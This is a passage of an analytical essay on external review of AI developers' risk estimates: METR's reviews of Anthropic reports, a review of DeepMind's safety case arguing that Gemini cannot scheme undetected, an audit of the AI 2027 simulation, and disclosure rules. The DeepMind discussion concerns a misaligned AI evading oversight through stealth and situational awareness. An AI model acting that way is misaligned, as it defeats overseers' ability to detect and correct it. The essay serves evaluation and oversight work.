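In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with the conclusion of another Anthropic report but found the evidence for it inadequate. The report argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had again used a staff survey, with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the system had automated research in any important field.

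An accountant following the PCAOB's standard for forecasts could not have signed such a report, because the standard requires checking whether the information supports the assumptions. METR agreed with Anthropic, but the more useful finding was that Anthropic's method could not have reliably detected a higher risk.

### The report of August 2026

Anthropic's next report, published on August 14, 2026, raised the rating for risk from misaligned systems from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its safety filters that it had missed for eleven months, and it raised its rating for risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Any risk model that used the strength of those filters as an input would have been wrong for that whole period.

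The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but made no redactions.

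The other review, by METR, went much deeper. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared twelve weeks after the report, a long delay when the subject is how fast AI is improving.

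In this case, METR had a number it could dispute. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public could read with what METR could read. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that indicator, but readers could not tell from it how close the indicator was to 2.

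METR also made its own estimate from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only uncertainty about each AI system's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' systems, the estimate was 1.4. The estimate therefore depended at least as much on the choice of model structure as on errors in the scores, which the interval alone doesn't show. Polls of Anthropic's staff were an even less reliable guide. On average, employees felt that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

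Deeper access gave METR a better estimate, but the public can check less of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered and which kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

### Reviewing a safety case from the outside

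*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft. Otherwise, the reviewers had only DeepMind's published material to work from.

In its safety case for the AI system Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argues that a misaligned system would need two abilities to cause severe harm, a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of them. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure but found no definition of "severe harm". They had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Nobody can estimate the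 probability of severe harm without a definition, because the chance of a $100 million loss may be many times the chance of a $1 billion loss.

The reviewers also could not tell who would use the system. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They saw no analysis of hazards and no estimate of how often safeguards would fail. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release.

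The reviewers' most important objection was to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and neither case involved intent, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind stated it.

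This kind of error is structural, so better test results cannot fix it. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that Gemini lacks one of the two abilities but 80% confident that severe harm requires both. If the two judgements are independent, the argument supports its conclusion with only 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% confidence.

Two of the reviewers tried to measure how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims. They found that the exercise forced them to think carefully, but the resulting figures were not directly useful. The review suggests that outsiders can find serious structural faults in a published argument without special access. They could not have found an error like Anthropic's misjudged training pressure, because that required looking at internal records.

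### What can a reviewer do with "very low"?

Anthropic and METR both give their verdicts in words. METR marks its agreement with each claim as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain". These labels show where the reviewers had doubts, but readers can't add or multiply them.

METR accepted that if each of the nine pathways in Anthropic's first report contributes little risk, the total is low. That inference depends on what "very low" means. If it means less than one in 10,000 for each pathway, the total is less than about one in 1,100. If it means less than 1%, the total could be as high as 9%, which few people would call low for a catastrophe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids this ambiguity by giving each phrase a probability range. In its reports, "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

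With numbers, a reviewer can test whether the parts of an argument support the whole. Barrett and colleagues reached their 99.3% standard for seven claims in two ways. If the claims are independent, the confidences multiply, so 95% confidence overall requires each to be

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

The other method adds up the chances that each claim is false. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed this sum, so for seven claims, a doubt of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.7%, per claim is enough to keep the total within 5%. This gives nearly the same answer without assuming independence, so the 99.3% standard is sufficient however the claims depend on each other. For an argument with 70 claims, the standard rises to about 99.93%. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would find even 99.3% very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events. Separate arguments for the same claim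 would help, provided that they don't share a flaw.

In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was "uncertain" about one of the four general claims behind it. That verdict is consistent if the other three claims and METR's outside evidence are sufficient, but too generous if the conclusion needs all four claims. Labels like "uncertain" are not enough to tell which is the case. Any reader could check if they had a probability for each claim and a statement of how the claims combine.

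A developer can also choose how much to claim. Suppose one developer claims that a system poses no cyber risk, and an outside reviewer is 80% confident in the argument. Another claims that the chance of severe harm is at most 1%, and the reviewer is 95% confident in that argument. If the chance of harm is 20% when an argument fails, the first claim leaves a risk of 0.2 × 20% = 4%, while the second leaves at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%.

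Reviewers can dispute a numerical range if its basis is stated. METR could challenge "not yet by a factor of 2" with a calculation, which a rating of "low" would not allow. However, numbers can give a false impression of precision, and Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible ones.

### Auditing a public simulation

The research group AI Futures Project published the code for the simulation behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The simulation forecasts when AI systems will be able to do the work of the best human programmers, so its result is a date rather than an amount of harm. With the code, critics could rerun the calculation using different inputs and equations, which METR could not do with Anthropic's reports.

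In June 2025 a writer who uses the name titotal did so. Part of the simulation starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person, and calculates how long this length takes to reach a target. In one version of the growth equation, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

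*T* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1

months. This total can never exceed 10*T*, however large *n* is. AI would therefore reach tasks of unlimited length within a fixed time, almost regardless of where it started. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes six months and the target is tasks of about 1,000 hours.

| | AI can now do one-hour tasks | AI can now do one-second tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
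| Every doubling takes six months | 60 months | 131 months | 71 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 39 months | 54 months | 15 months |

With the accelerating equation, a system 3,600 times less capable would reach the target only 15 months later. Correcting the starting value could not fix this, so the fault is in the model's structure. titotal also criticised the parameters, mainly the high probability that the forecasters gave to accelerating growth on little evidence. The program also did not match its published description, which included a curve, fitted to benchmark scores, that the simulation did not use.

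Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and changed the model, but still defended accelerating growth, arguing that an AI system that can already do very long tasks may need few new skills to do even longer ones. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

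Events have since favoured the original timetable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the doubling of speed METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which is not quite the quantity in the simulation, and its finding is weak evidence about the growth equation. A forecast can be accurate even if part of its structure is hard to defend, just as the wrong efficiency value gave the better prediction in O'Hagan's example. But titotal's audit still lets anyone repeat the calculation and see which equation and which parameter were in dispute, which no review of Anthropic has done.

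### What the rules require

No current rule requires a developer to let outsiders audit the probabilities in a risk estimate. The European Union's code of practice comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm, but they may express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the AI system, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. These tests can supply inputs for a risk model even if no one checks how the developer turns those inputs into a probability.

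California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how far third parties took part, but it does not require them to involve third parties. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or security, but it must describe the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban would be much easier to enforce if a developer stated a probability than if it only called the risk "low".

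At the federal level, companies have so far made promises, such as the pledge by signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord and reports that the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A company can withdraw such access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests even during METR's eleven-week assessment.

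### Who should maintain the models?

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to make AI risk models more dependable. The experts saw no way to validate such models against catastrophes that have not happened, so they looked for partial substitutes.

The workshop paper recommends using Shapley values to test whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the estimates. A Shapley value is an input's average contribution to a change in the result, across every order in which the inputs could be changed. In the earlier comparison of two teams' attack models, the disputed input accounted for 25 successes if the reviewer changed it first and 50 if last, so its Shapley value is 37.5. The paper also suggests that an error in an input matters less if the result hardly responds to that input. However, a result can also be unresponsive because the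 model is wrong. The result of *AI 2027* hardly responded to the current ability of AI because the growth equation was at fault, not because current ability is unimportant.

Experiments can test single inputs more directly. Suppose a risk model assumes that an AI system raises novices' chance of completing a step from 40% to 60%, but in a randomised trial with 100 novices in each group, 45 succeed without the system and 50 with it. The increase is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 19, so the assumed 20-point increase is probably too high. Jackson and colleagues would make this comparison before the builder puts the trial's result into the model, because afterwards the result could no longer test the input.

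They also want a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the builder's confidence in it, so that reviewers can quickly find the inputs that new information affects. Records of how criminals use AI services could supply some of this information, but usually only the AI developer has them.

Some participants thought developers should build at least the basic risk models, because they know their systems best, and independent evaluators should then challenge or extend those models. The same organisation should not advise a developer and later audit it. Assigning evaluators at random would further reduce the developer's influence, since a reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Participants also considered a body like the IPCC that would compare models from several independent groups, but they worried that governments and companies would press it to understate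 the risks.

### Should developers publish inputs that could help attackers?

Publishing a detailed risk model can help attackers. If the model gives the chance of success and the uplift from AI at each step of an attack, criminals can see which step stops most of them and where AI would help most. This may add little to what experienced ransomware criminals know, but for biological weapons, a list of the hardest steps and the tools that make them easier could be dangerous. Nobody can withdraw such a list once it is public.

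Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and these explain most of the redactions whose purpose is known. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four of its five redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered all five reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic said the much larger redactions of November 2026 were aimed at information that could speed up other AI developers. Speeding up rivals might also increase the risk, but that is a different reason for secrecy from keeping information away from attackers, and a reviewer should ask which reason applies to each redaction.

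The case for openness is strongest while methods are immature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop out of judgements nobody else can examine. Publication attracts critics a developer would not have thought to invite, such as titotal, who was not part of any official review. The people who would suffer from an attack also have a claim to know how someone decided that the risk was acceptable.

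The workshop participants favoured publishing general findings and sharing detailed scenarios and parameters only with trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameters, which can be more sensitive and less relevant elsewhere. They also suggested legal protection for those who report a risk in good faith before a remedy exists, because a company that fears a lawsuit may avoid recording the risk.

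If a developer published only the structure of its model, outsiders could look for missing pathways and run the model with their own inputs, but they could not discover that the developer's inputs are wrong. The developer can reduce this problem by deciding separately whether to publish each input. The number of ransomware groups and the average ransom come largely from public sources, and SaferAI published its figures for both. For an input that must stay secret, a reviewer with full access could publish how sensitive the decision is to it. For example, the reviewer might state that the estimated harm would exceed the regulator's limit if the hidden probability were 30% higher, and that this probability is based on one team's judgement. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, while the public would learn that the decision depends on a number only a few people have seen.
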